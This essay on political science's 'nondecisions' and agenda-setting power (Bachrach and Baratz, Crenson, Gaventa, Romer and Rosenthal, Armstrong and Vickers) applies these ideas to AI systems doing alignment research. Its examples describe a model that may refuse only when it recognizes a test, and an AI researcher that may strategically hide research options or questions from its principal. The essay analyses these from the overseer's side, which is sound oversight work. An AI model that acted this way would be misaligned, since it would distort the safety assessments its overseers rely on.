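# Nondecisions and the second face of power in research agendas set by AI

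## What is a nondecision, and what is the second face of power?

In political science, a nondecision occurs when a community's values, rules or power relations keep a grievance or question from becoming a matter for decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two scholars at Bryn Mawr College, developed the idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) and *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). The first face of power is winning decisions that others openly contest, and the second is limiting which issues come up for decision.

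The idea came out of a dispute over who runs American cities. It now bears on AI because developers have begun to hand AI safety research to AI systems, and whoever does research usually has some say in which questions it addresses.

### Dahl's method in New Haven

By the early 1960s, sociologists and political scientists in the United States disagreed about who held power in cities. Sociologists such as Floyd Hunter, who studied Atlanta, tended to find a small elite in charge. Political scientists tended to find that many groups shared power, and called themselves pluralists. Their best-known study was Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), about New Haven, Connecticut.

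Dahl had earlier given a general definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *The Faces of Power Revisited* (Baldwin, 2021) recounts that, to measure power in New Haven, he studied decisions in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and ranked people by their success in initiating policy. His "rough test" of influence was how often a person gets an important policy through against opposition, vetoes a policy that others have initiated, or initiates one that nobody opposes. Different people ranked highest in different areas, and from this Dahl drew the pluralist conclusion that no single group governed the city.

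Bachrach and Baratz thought the pluralists were right to criticize the sociologists but had overlooked a form of power themselves. A count of wins and losses covers only the issues that somebody brought to a decision. If a city's business leaders could keep a tax proposal from ever reaching the council, that power would not appear in the count. *Two Faces of Power* compares two ways A can harm B by taking part in decisions. A can take part openly, or only by working to sustain values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of public view. Such work can be visible, as in fights in Congress over cloture, the vote that ends a filibuster. But when it is most successful, an observer cannot tie it to a decision on any specific issue.

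Baldwin accepts the point about power but rejects it as a description of Dahl. *Who Governs?* used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked one of them. The book also discusses cases of the second face. Dahl once calculated that one could distinguish about 14,000 types of influence, so the label "one-dimensional" fits him poorly. Baldwin reads the dispute as mostly about measurement. Even on that reading, Bachrach and Baratz's complaint largely stands, because an accurate record of contested decisions can still give a misleading picture of who holds power.

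### The definition of 1963

Bachrach and Baratz developed the idea more fully in their 1963 article. They wrote that a nondecision-making situation exists when certain forces, alone or in combination, effectively prevent grievances from becoming full-fledged issues that call for decisions. They named four such forces: the community's dominant values, the accepted rules of the game, the existing power relations among groups, and the instruments of force. Dominant values can make a complaint look eccentric before anyone has argued its merits. A rule requiring unanimous votes discourages anyone who expects even one objector from raising an issue. Power relations matter when someone has a complaint about their own boss, and force matters when people are jailed for complaining.

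A latent issue is a grievance that has not become a matter for decision. Bachrach and Baratz used the phrase "mobilization of bias", borrowed from E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), for the arrangement that keeps such issues from being decided. The phrase refers to values, rules and procedures, not personal prejudice. These let some issues come up for decision and keep others out, which benefits some people and disadvantages others.

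Bachrach and Baratz distinguished a nondecision from a decision not to act. A town council that votes down a petition for a new school has made a decision, and so has a council that postpones the petition until next year, because in both cases the members chose between alternatives. In a nondecision, the choice never reaches the body that would have to make it. Bachrach and Baratz argued that the mere existence of the mobilization of bias is enough to stop a latent issue from becoming a question for decision, so nobody has to act against that issue in particular. They anticipated the objection that nobody can observe a nonevent, and replied that one can observe both the latent issue and the bias. Critics have disputed this reply ever since.

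Bachrach and Baratz's example was Springdale, a rural town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had described in *Small Town in Mass Society* (1958). The school administrators there had basic grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that nonprofessionals held most positions of leadership. So they kept their grievances to themselves. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that staying silent was itself a decision by the administrators, but it did not result from anyone else's decision about their grievances. The administrators understood that the town's leaders could use authority, power and influence against them, and often did. The leaders upheld the mobilization of bias, perhaps "indirectly and unconsciously".

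The article defines those three words narrowly. A has *power* over B when their values or aims conflict and B gives way for fear of losing something B values more. A has *influence* when B changes course without any threat, for instance out of respect for A. A has *authority* when B complies because A's demand seems reasonable given B's own values. The article also describes *manipulation*, in which B complies without recognizing where the demand came from or exactly what it was. If a Springdale administrator stayed silent, the minutes of a town meeting would look the same whether he feared for his job, looked up to the town's leaders, or thought unanimity was a sensible rule.

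Springdale was less closed than the example suggests. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that Vidich and Bensman also described a Community Club whose members pushed the village board to act. When a measure had enough support, the board gave way to avoid facing a rival slate of candidates. Bachrach and Baratz recognized that latent issues can become open ones, and gave the demands of Black Americans in the South as an example from their own time. They expected that defenders of the existing order would then turn the mobilization of bias directly and consciously against the people demanding redress. Dahl's method can detect the conflict once it is open.

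### Anticipated reactions

The Springdale administrators kept quiet although no one had refused them yet, and the village board yielded before it faced a challenger. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust what they ask for to what they expect others to accept. Bachrach and Baratz used the rule to warn against inferring power from success. A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like may see every one pass and still have no power over Congress.

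*Two Faces of Power* had applied the same reasoning to New Haven a year earlier. Mayor Richard Lee ran the city's urban renewal programme alongside a body of prominent residents, the Citizens Action Commission. The commission neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl considered it virtually powerless. He also remarked that Lee was very good at judging what the commission would support or reject. The paper argued that the commission's silence might as plausibly mean it was so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose.

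Wolfinger replied that the commission's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven had come to believe the mayor controlled the commission. The renewal programme was also large. On a measure based on federal renewal grants, New Haven scored $790.25 per resident in 1966, against a mean of $53.51 for all cities. This is evidence against the view that the commission constrained the mayor, but it is not decisive, because the members may have wanted a large programme. The commission's silence is consistent with either explanation, and we can't choose between them without knowing what Lee would have proposed if the commission had not existed.

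According to Baldwin, Dahl revised his definition in 1976 so that A influences B when A's preferences lead to a change in B's behaviour, partly because this made it easier to take anticipated reactions into account.

### The definition of 1970

Bachrach and Baratz changed their definition in *Power and Poverty* (1970), which drew on fieldwork in Baltimore. In the new definition, as Wolfinger quotes it, a nondecision is a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting of a latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's values or interests.

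The new wording narrows the definition by requiring someone to make a decision. In Springdale, the administrators' silence would count as the result of a nondecision only if a leader's decision had produced it, and the 1963 article identifies no such decision. The word "manifest" broadens the definition. A council that openly debates a petition and votes it down has made an ordinary decision under the 1963 definition, but if the petition threatened the council's interests, the 1970 definition counts the same vote as a nondecision as well. Wolfinger objected that a decision-maker now seemed to commit a nondecision every time he won. He listed what the book counted as nondecisions in Baltimore: conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and even the main business association's support for racial integration, on the ground that it helped to keep middle-class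 and militant Black residents apart.

The change made nondecisions easier to study, because a decision is an event that a researcher can look for. But the new definition excluded the case in which nobody acts, which was the most original part of the idea, and included open contests that the first face already covered.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, attributed part of the trouble to Bachrach and Baratz's failure to distinguish between nondecisions caused by covert control and those caused by a general mobilization of bias. Their 1963 article contains both. Its opening pages describe nondecision-making as a practice in which somebody manipulates values and institutions so that only "safe" issues come up. The definition near its end describes a situation that can arise without a manipulator. The later passage is the better guide for research agendas, because a question can go missing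 from a programme without anyone having suppressed it. A claim that someone did suppress it needs separate evidence.

Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The Springdale administrators kept quiet about what they knew they wanted, but Lukes was interested in people who have no complaint because the powerful have shaped what they want, for example through ideology. *Lukes on power* quotes his view that a latent conflict can remain between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of people who may not be conscious of having them. Lukes held that claims about these interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute, but an observer making such claims can no longer rely on what the people concerned say.

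### Delegated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that act as their developers and users intend, and how to check whether a given system does. AI systems now do part of this work. An AI system that does research tasks is an AI researcher, and the person or body that delegates the research and has to rely on it is the principal. The principal might be a company's safety team or a government institute. A programme's research agenda is the set of questions it takes up and the effort it gives to each. Principals seldom act on a single result. They combine many results into an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement of how likely a system is to be safe, and use it to make decisions such as whether to release a model.

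Suppose a company facing such a decision asks an AI researcher to investigate the new model. The AI researcher sends the model 1,000 requests for help with crimes and reports that the model refused 990 of them. A member of staff rereads the transcripts and finds that the scoring program counted 60 replies as refusals although they gave the help requested, so the true figure is 930. The company could catch the AI researcher's error because the report contained a number and the transcripts behind it.

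In a second version of the story, 990 and every other figure in the report are correct. But nobody has asked whether the model refuses because it recognizes a test, and whether it would help an ordinary user who made the same request. This is an unraised question, meaning one that matters to the principal's decision but that nobody in the programme put forward. Rereading the transcripts will not reveal it, because each one supports the report's claims, yet the overall safety assessment may be far too favourable. If the AI researcher had listed the question and advised against pursuing it because of the cost, the principal could have accepted or overruled that advice, and either would have been a decision. Without that advice, the principal has made no decision about the question. Someone on the staff may have had a doubt about the tests and not mentioned it, in which case there was a latent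 issue, as in Springdale, or the doubt may never have occurred to anyone.

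## Can an issue that never came up be studied?

Political scientists have studied issues that never came up. Unlike researchers who study ordinary decisions, they have to justify expecting the issue to arise and identify what stopped it. Raymond Wolfinger argued in 1971 that such research could not show who holds power. Two field studies, one of air pollution in American cities and one of a mining valley in Appalachia, give some idea of how far he was right.

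### Wolfinger's objection

Wolfinger observed that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, not even the two scholars who introduced the idea. He blamed the concept, which he thought made unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were difficult or impossible to gather. He thought even the data researchers could gather did not support sensible conclusions about the distribution of power.

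Some of the assumptions were about the people who supposedly suppressed issues. Critics of Dahl tended to treat New Haven's social and economic elites as one group, but Dahl had counted 231 social notables and 238 economic notables, and only 24 people were both. The rich also don't always care about city politics. Wolfinger cited *Middletown in Transition* (1937), by Robert and Helen Lynd, in which one very wealthy family took no part in civic affairs. Political activists tend to hold stronger ideological views than their followers, and Richard Merelman had doubted in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968) that such people would spend their time perpetually keeping issues from being decided.

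The first problem with data is that interviews, the obvious way to look for a latent issue, may not reveal it. In *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz warned that asking people directly what they wanted and why they had kept quiet would achieve little, because they might be unaware of what had happened, want to conceal it, or be preoccupied with their defeat. They advised researchers to study the political and social views of everyone concerned. Wolfinger pointed out that their own book on Baltimore reports no results from such a study and hardly mentions their sample survey of residents. The book also contains no account of who received the city's benefits and who bore its burdens, although Bachrach and Baratz had criticized the pluralists for neglecting outcomes.

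Suppose a researcher does get the data and finds that tenants in a poor district have never asked the city for help with their rents, although the researcher's theory of political interests predicts that they would have if left to themselves. Wolfinger argued that somebody may have exercised power over the tenants or the theory may be wrong, and that their silence is consistent with both. He also cited Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that it can be rational for an individual to stay out of a collective effort because one more person makes little difference to the result. If Olson is right, we should often expect silence from a large group with a common grievance, whether or not anyone is exercising power over it.

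The 1970 definition seemed to count every victory as a nondecision, which made these problems worse. If a leader makes a nondecision by winning an open vote and also by never having to face one, it is hard to see what a researcher could observe that would count against the claim. Wolfinger also quoted the book's statement that "simply supporting the established political process" tends to have the same effect, a description that would seem to fit most voters. Replying to Wolfinger in the same issue of the journal, Frederick Frey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (*Comment*, 1971) thought the new wording was better in one respect, because it no longer assumed a dominant group defending the status quo.

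Wolfinger concluded that political science could do without the concept. Scholars were already studying how forms of government affect policy, and how people acquire their political views, without mentioning nondecisions. One of his examples was research on how the organization of legislatures affects what they do, which he said was about "mobilizations of bias" under another name. In saying so, he conceded that researchers can study the effects of a bias if they can compare legislatures with different rules and trace differences in policy to those rules. But they could not learn from such a comparison why a particular group kept quiet about a particular grievance, which is what Bachrach and Baratz wanted to explain.

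### Which missing issues need explaining?

Springdale's village board never took up the school administrators' grievances. Presumably it never took up a plan for an underground railway either, but explaining that doesn't require a theory of power. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, quotes the pluralist Nelson Polsby's 1963 argument that for every event that occurs there must be an infinity of alternatives that did not, so a researcher needs some way to decide which of them matter. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but he objected to letting an outside observer draw up the list without regard to what residents wanted or did, because the observer's preferences would then probably determine the findings. Wolfinger agreed, and thought the endless supply of possible nondecisions made the concept adaptable to various ideologies.

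Pluralists also had to choose what to study. Frey noted that reconstructing how a city made its decisions takes so much time and skilled labour that a researcher can cover very few issues. But pluralists could at least choose among things that had happened.

A drawback of Polsby's test is that it mostly admits cases that pluralists could already study, since he thought the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of capturing the goals that people explicitly pursue. In a 1970 article on Newark, New Jersey, Michael Parenti proposed a broader test, which would count any widely felt deprivation that fails to become an issue because the people who suffer it cannot force a confrontation. Wolfinger replied that Parenti had not applied this test himself. The Newark article describes several disputes between the city administration and a small neighbourhood group that were already in the open.

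Bachrach and Baratz answered that a researcher can observe the latent issue and the bias even though the nondecision itself is invisible. They compared the researcher to a court, which infers intent from actions. They conceded that there was no shortcut and that their approach was harder to apply than Dahl's. In 1970 they added more specific instructions, which Lukes quotes. The investigator should look for grievances, including covert ones that the political system has not recognized as worthy of attention. If there is no conflict, open or covert, the investigator must presume that people agree with the existing arrangements, in which case "nondecision-making is impossible". Bachrach and Baratz thought that whether universal agreement was genuine might be a question for a philosopher.

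The 1970 instructions make the claim testable, since a researcher who finds no grievance has to give it up. In Springdale the test works well enough, because Vidich and Bensman learned what the school administrators were unhappy about. But the test leaves out people who have never formed a complaint, and it is hard to combine with the warning against direct questioning. Bachrach and Baratz themselves later suspected, in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), that their idea of an interest was too narrow for cases in which nobody appears to dissent, and that they may have been wrong to rely on what people regard as their own interests.

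Frey divided research on nonissues into two phases, neither of which requires finding a complaint. The researcher first establishes that people in a certain position could be expected to try to influence a decision, then looks for the mechanisms of power that prevented the attempt. The expectation can come from a theory of how people behave or from a comparison with other places. Frey credited Andrew McFarland with a similar position, and thought that Bachrach and Baratz had hinted at it when they distinguished the latent issue from the bias. Under Frey's approach, the underground railway does not need investigating, because no theory predicts that the residents of a rural town will demand one, and other rural towns do not have them.

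In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger agreed that analysts who look only at open conflict will miss many exercises of power, though he knew of no researcher who had said otherwise. Dahl's test had included proposals that nobody opposed, but it could not detect proposals that people considered but decided not to make. Wolfinger also said that he and Frey both found Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory.

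Lukes explained why the researcher needs the two steps. To say that A exercised power over B is to say that, without A, B would have thought or acted differently. If A and B are openly fighting over a tax, we know what B would have done, because B was trying to do it. If B is silent, the researcher needs other grounds for saying what B would have done, and must also specify how A prevented it. Lukes also objected that Wolfinger and Polsby had wrongly drawn a conclusion about the world from a point about method, since power may have been at work even where nobody can prove it. Lukes is right, but anyone who claims that power was at work still has to show it.

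We can combine Frey's and Lukes's requirements into one rule. Anyone who claims that something kept an issue from coming up should state which issue would otherwise have come up and on what grounds (the baseline), and identify what stopped it (the mechanism). Stating a baseline answers Polsby, because it picks out a few missing issues from an infinite number. Identifying a mechanism partly answers Wolfinger's worry that the theory may simply be wrong, because the mechanism can sometimes be checked. For example, if tenants stay silent because a landlord has evicted people who complained, a researcher may be able to find the evictions.

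### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) applied this kind of reasoning to American cities. Many of them had dirty air for years before it became a political issue, and Crenson wanted to know why some took it up later than others. As Lukes recounts, Crenson first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social characteristics of the population fully explained the differences. He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted on air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

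Crenson attributed the delay mainly to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity. East Chicago, by contrast, had several steel companies. At first, people in Gary did not raise the issue because they anticipated how U.S. Steel would react. When activists began to raise it, they could not get the company to take a position for or against a law. One activist remembered that the executives would agree pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and thought an open fight might have achieved something. The city eventually acted largely because the federal or state government was threatening to. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel influenced even the content of the law, though it seldom intervened directly.

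Crenson used East Chicago as a baseline, so he did not have to rely on his own opinion that Gary's residents should have objected to the smoke. Similar people breathing similar air had acted on it thirteen years earlier. This is a good answer to Polsby. The dates are less informative than they look, though, because they show when each city passed its law, not when people first complained. For some of the time before Gary's law passed in 1962, activists there were openly asking for one, and Dahl's method could have recorded those attempts. The evidence for a nondecision comes from the years before that, when people kept quiet because of what they expected from U.S. Steel.

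Comparing two cities also leaves other differences uncontrolled. Gary had a strong party organization, and East Chicago had none when it passed its law. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that air pollution tended not to flourish as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and that it did worse where industry stayed silent about it. A strong party generally held the issue back, because clean air does not provide the specific benefits that party machines look for. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party could use it to bargain for industrial influence. Gary had both a strong party and a powerful company, so the survey gives little reason to blame the party for the delay there and strengthens the case against U.S. Steel.

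The survey showed associations, but causation could run in either direction. Political leaders may believe a steel company is powerful partly because nobody in their city has ever challenged it. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that he had reduced the 51 cities to little more than "statistical artifacts". He also thought Crenson's framework required a precise boundary between what is political and what is not, which nobody could draw. In Gary, the issue might have become political when the first activist visited the company or only when the city's government took it up.

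A simpler rival explanation is that people in Gary disliked the smoke but put up with it because they thought a pollution law would threaten their jobs. Lukes considered the baseline well supported, but he repeatedly added the condition that cleaner air would not have meant unemployment. Residents of a city with one dominant employer had more reason to worry about losing jobs than residents of a city with several. If Gary's residents kept quiet for that reason and were right about the economics of steel, their silence was a reasonable choice between two things they wanted. If they were wrong and the company had encouraged their mistake, their silence would be better evidence of power.

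Crenson himself argued that, in cities generally, the costs of pollution control fall on a few firms, which have a strong reason to resist, while the benefits are spread so thinly that few people have much reason to campaign. This argument, which is close to Olson's, helps explain why clean air was slow to become an issue anywhere. But it applied in East Chicago too, so it cannot by itself explain why Gary was slower.

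The survey also found that cities tended to ignore dirty air where business and industrial development was a local concern. Crenson concluded that promoting one issue can drive others away, contrary to the pluralist view that issues rise and fall independently. This does not require anyone to fear the steel company. A city council busy attracting factories may neglect pollution even if no factory owner has objected to discussing it.

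Lukes thought Crenson had justified both the baseline and the mechanism. The baseline seems stronger to me. A reputation for power must have a source, and Merelman had argued that past and present demonstrations of power are the least fallible guide to what people will anticipate. Crenson emphasized that U.S. Steel's reputation worked without "acts of power" to support it. That makes it harder to tell whether the company frightened people or they merely assumed it would object.

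Gary was also a favourable case for this kind of research. Lukes pointed out that hardly anyone disputes people's interest in not being poisoned, and that Crenson had data from comparable places where people had acted on that interest. Many claims about missing issues have neither advantage.

### The Clear Fork Valley

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa studied the Clear Fork Valley over a long period. The valley lies in the mining region of central Appalachia and crosses parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. Corporations owned by outsiders controlled much of its land and minerals, while many of its people were poor. Gaventa asked why he seemed to find quiescence amid such inequality, where "one might intuitively expect upheaval", and under what conditions rebellion begins to emerge.

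Gaventa's baseline was an expectation of upheaval, based on a general view of how people respond to inequality. To find the mechanism, he studied how industry arrived in the valley, how the company came to dominate it, and how union protest rose from 1929 to 1933 and was put down. He then examined issues and nonissues in contemporary local politics and the movement for reform in the miners' union. He concluded that power had brought some issues and voices into politics and kept others out. He thought that in its extreme form, power had led people to accept and even defend an unjust state of affairs, as Lukes had argued it could.

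Gaventa's evidence of suppressed grievance combined severe inequality, present silence and a history of defeated protest. The history matters most. Inequality alone would leave him open to Wolfinger's objection that the theory might be wrong, because people in many places live with inequality without rebelling. The protests around 1930 show that miners in the same valley had once been willing to act. Lukes recommended similar evidence, such as what people do when those in power loosen their control, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when a way out appears. Members of India's lowest castes had at various times converted to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered hope of escape from caste discrimination. Lukes took this as evidence that they had not simply agreed with the caste system.

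An earlier protest is still an imperfect baseline. The people of the valley in the 1970s may have wanted different things from the people of 1930. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed reasons why subordinate groups comply, and Lukes reproduces the list. Such groups may get enough in return to make compliance worthwhile, or they may depend on the existing system for esteem or identity. They may not recognize their interests. They may stand to lose too much by resisting, or force and inertia may keep them compliant. Tilly's final answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agreed. A researcher who has shown that a valley is quiet and unequal still has to find out which of these reasons apply, because only some of them involve anybody keeping an issue from being raised.

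Tilly's list also includes the possibility that people are resisting all the time in ways that outsiders do not notice. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), James Scott argued that no system of power can secure complete consent, and that Gaventa may have overlooked resistance that the people of the valley hid from researchers as well as from elites. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited* (2018), Gaventa called this one of the most useful critiques of his book. If Scott is right, researchers first need to establish whether the issue was really missing.

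Later events in the region support Scott to some extent. In the four counties that contain the valley, about 80% of voters chose Donald Trump in 2016, and commentators treated Appalachia as a conservative region. Gaventa objected that they had ignored widespread local resistance, past and present. Over the previous forty years, two large community organizations had grown up in Tennessee and Kentucky and campaigned against destructive mining and unequal taxation. Someone who looked only at presidential elections would have concluded that nobody was raising these issues.

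Both organizations emerged from research by activists, who documented how unequally land was owned and then used the findings to mobilize residents. This suggests that a lack of information had helped keep the issue from being raised. The research could also have created the grievance. We cannot tell which from the history alone, since either way the campaign would begin after the findings came out. Gaventa had worked in the region as a scholar and activist from 1971 to 1996. He had long known the people he wrote about, but Wolfinger would have wanted to check which issues such an involved observer identified as missing.

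### Covert control and general bias

An issue may be kept down by particular people exercising covert control or by a general bias that nobody intends. Debnam accused Bachrach and Baratz of conflating the two, and also noticed a difference between them that a researcher can use. People exercising covert control would be expected to keep down only the issues that threaten them, while a general bias need not favour the decision-makers. For example, a rule that every vote must be unanimous will stop the mayor's proposals as readily as his opponents'.

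Wolfinger gives an example in a note. Delbert Miller studied Seattle in the 1950s by asking who had a reputation for influence, and identified a group of big businessmen as the city's power structure. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have limited unions' power to require membership. They were afraid to support it publicly, and it was defeated. Their own covert control over the city cannot explain their silence.

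Debnam believed that the study of decisions could already do everything the concept of a nondecision was supposed to do. He thought it was legitimate to ask why a community had failed to act, but that the answer concerned community power only if the inaction was intentional. Crenson's account of Gary does not clearly meet this standard. The executives who agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing may have been following a strategy, or they may have had none, in which case people in Gary were reacting to a reputation that nobody was using against them.

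In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz replied that Debnam had contradicted himself by claiming that the study of decisions could reveal acts of this kind while also describing them as nonevents that nobody could observe. They were right if he meant the same acts both times. But the two claims are compatible if one is about covert control and the other about general bias. A secret instruction to drop an issue is an event that a researcher might find, whereas a widely shared assumption that the issue is not worth raising need not involve any such event. The distinction between covert control and general bias is therefore still needed, despite the charge of contradiction.

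Lukes took a less demanding view of intention than Debnam. He thought people could exercise power without knowing the consequences of their actions, provided they could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the public even if its managers do not know this, because they could have tested for the danger. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful. On this view, U.S. Steel's responsibility would depend partly on whether its executives could have known that their silence was discouraging people from asking for clean air.

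The same distinctions apply to the company in the earlier example, whose AI researcher tested a new model without asking whether the model behaved differently when it recognized a test. If the company's staff had asked this question about each of the previous three models, that would be a reasonable baseline, though someone would still have to check that the question was as relevant to the new one. The mechanism might be a rule that the AI researcher may propose only questions it can answer within a day. Such a rule is a general bias, so it should also have excluded slow questions whose answers were likely to make the model look safer. If the research plan includes those questions and omits only the slow ones likely to have unwelcome answers, the rule is a poor explanation, and the company has more reason to look for deliberate omission.

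## How much can an agent gain by choosing what to propose?

In Gary and the Clear Fork Valley, researchers had to work out what people would have asked for if nothing had held them back. A formal model avoids this problem because its author specifies what everyone wants and which options exist. We can then calculate how much someone gains by choosing which options to propose. The gain can be large even when the final decision-maker inspects every proposal perfectly.

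### The agenda setter

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum on public spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law usually fixes, such as zero or last year's budget. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter wants to spend as much as possible.

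Suppose a single voter's ideal budget is 5, and the voter likes a budget less the further it is from 5. The fallback is 1. The voter prefers anything between 1 and 9 to the fallback, and is indifferent at 9, which is as far from 5 as 1 is. If the voter says yes when indifferent, as Romer and Rosenthal assumed, a setter who wants 9 can propose it and get it. The voter would much rather have 5, but nobody has proposed it. With open competition, someone else could propose 5 and win.

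The setter's power depends on the fallback. If the fallback rises from 1 to 3, the voter will accept nothing above 7, and if it rises to 5, the setter cannot gain by proposing anything. Romer and Rosenthal proved a similar result for many voters. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and may increase it. Voters may therefore be better off if the setter can levy some tax without asking them. In one example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will approve spending on a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can get a new one so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

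Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon. School districts there could raise a limited amount without a vote, based on their 1916 spending plus 6% a year. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should spend more today than otherwise similar districts, because their voters face a worse fallback if they reject a proposal. If proposals compete freely, the 1916 figure should make no difference.

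The model assumes that the setter knows what voters want, that everybody votes, and that there is only one vote. It also assumes that the setter wants unlimited spending. Miller and Moe pointed out, in discussing similar models of bureaucracy, that different assumptions about what officials want can lead to quite different conclusions about what they do. Romer and Rosenthal's result still holds if the setter is instead the group that wants the most spending. The group proposes no more than its own ideal amount but otherwise behaves in the same way.

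The remedies are to improve the fallback or to let other people make proposals. Suppose an AI researcher proposes a plan for testing a new model, and the company has no other plan and a release date in two weeks. The company will accept almost any plan that is better than no tests. If it had an adequate plan in reserve, it could reject the AI's proposal.

### Keeping the gate closed

A setter who wants 1 can get it by proposing nothing, because the fallback then stays in place. Political scientists call this power gatekeeping. The voter is as badly off with 1 as with 9, since both are 4 away from the voter's ideal, but Dahl's method would record only the proposal of 9.

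A gatekeeper may also stay silent about a change that everybody would welcome. Suppose a committee's ideal is 2, the fallback is still 1, and the voter is free to amend whatever the committee proposes. Both prefer 2 to 1. But if the committee proposes 2, the voter will amend it to 5, which the committee likes less than 1, so the committee proposes nothing. If the rules forbade amendments, the committee would propose 2 and the voter would accept. An observer who saw only the committee's silence might wrongly conclude that it opposed any increase.

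The value of gatekeeping therefore depends on what other people can do before and after the gatekeeper acts. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traces the power of committees in the U.S. Congress to the rules about the order in which members propose, amend and veto. It emphasizes the last stage, the conference that settles differences between the House and the Senate. It also notes that the House has explicit procedures for reducing its committees' monopoly over which bills reach the floor. These procedures help only members who already know which bill a committee is holding back.

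### Delegated project choice

In the referendum, everyone knows that a budget of 5 is possible, but a principal who delegates research often doesn't know which options exist. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) studied a principal who lets an agent with different preferences choose a project. The principal can verify the chosen project's characteristics but doesn't know which others were available. In an earlier version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explained that the idea came from merger control. A competition authority can examine the merger that a firm proposes, but the firm may have passed over another that was less profitable but better for the public.

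In a small example, the principal will fund one project. Project B is always available and is worth 4 to the principal and 6 to the agent. Project A is available with probability p and is worth 10 to the principal and 2 to the agent. Only the agent knows whether A is available. If the principal allows both projects, the agent always proposes B, and the principal gets 4. If the principal bars B, the agent proposes A when it is available and nothing otherwise, so the principal gets 10p on average. Barring B is therefore better for the principal when p is more than 0.4.

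Suppose p is 0.7. A principal who could see every available project would get 8.2 on average, and the agent would get 3.2. When the principal allows both projects without seeing what is available, the principal gets 4 and the agent gets 6. Choosing what to show therefore raises the agent's payoff by 2.8 and lowers the principal's by 4.2.

Checking B more carefully doesn't help. The agent shows B whether or not A is available, so a principal who confirms that B is worth exactly 4 should still think that A was available with probability p. The principal could allow both projects a hundred times, check B perfectly each time, and learn nothing about p. If the principal barred B for a while, it could estimate p by counting how often the agent shows A. But an agent who understood this might occasionally hold A back to make it look rare, giving up 2 now in the hope of getting 6 later.

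Armstrong and Vickers's remedy is a permission rule, which the principal announces before the agent knows which projects are available. They showed that if the agent ever has a choice of projects, the principal should forbid some that would be worth having. The more a project is worth to the agent, the further the best rule departs from allowing everything the principal would like. In one of their examples, a project's value to the agent is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its value to the principal between −1 and 1. The number of available projects varies randomly around an average of m. A principal who cares only about their own payoff should permit a project worth u to the agent only if it is worth at least mu/(4 + mu) to the principal. A project worth the maximum of 1 to the agent must therefore be worth at least 0.5 to the principal when the average is four projects, and about 0.93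 when it is 50.

The rule works only if the principal sticks to it. In the example, when the agent reports that no permitted project is available, the principal can choose B, worth 4, or nothing. If the agent expects the principal to give in and accept B, it will never show A. A company that has announced it will not release a model based only on a refusal test will face a similar temptation when that is the only test it has.

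The principal must also be able to judge a project's value once the agent has shown it. Armstrong and Vickers noted that the outcome can still be uncertain, as long as the principal and the agent have the same information about it. This condition is doubtful for research, because the person who proposes a question often has a better idea of whether it will lead anywhere. The rule in their example also uses the project's value to the agent, which an employer may not know. Armstrong and Vickers (2009) added a version in which the principal cannot observe this value.

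### If the agent has no fixed preference

The arithmetic above assumes that the agent always prefers B. An AI researcher may not have stable preferences over projects, and the question it proposes may depend on the wording of its instructions. Whether AI researchers have reasons to omit questions is a separate issue, but the answer affects what the principal should do.

Suppose instead that the agent has no preference and picks at random when both projects are available. If the principal allows both, the average payoff is now 4 + 3p, because the agent shows A half the time that A is available. Barring B still yields 10p, so it is better only when p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57, rather than 0.4. If p is between 0.4 and 0.57, a principal who wrongly assumes that the agent prefers B will bar B when allowing both would give a higher average payoff.

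The agent's preferences also determine how much the principal can learn from seeing B about whether A was available. If the agent prefers B, seeing it leaves the probability that A was available at p. If the agent picks at random and p is 0.7, the probability falls to about 0.54. If the agent shares the principal's preferences, seeing B proves that A was not available.

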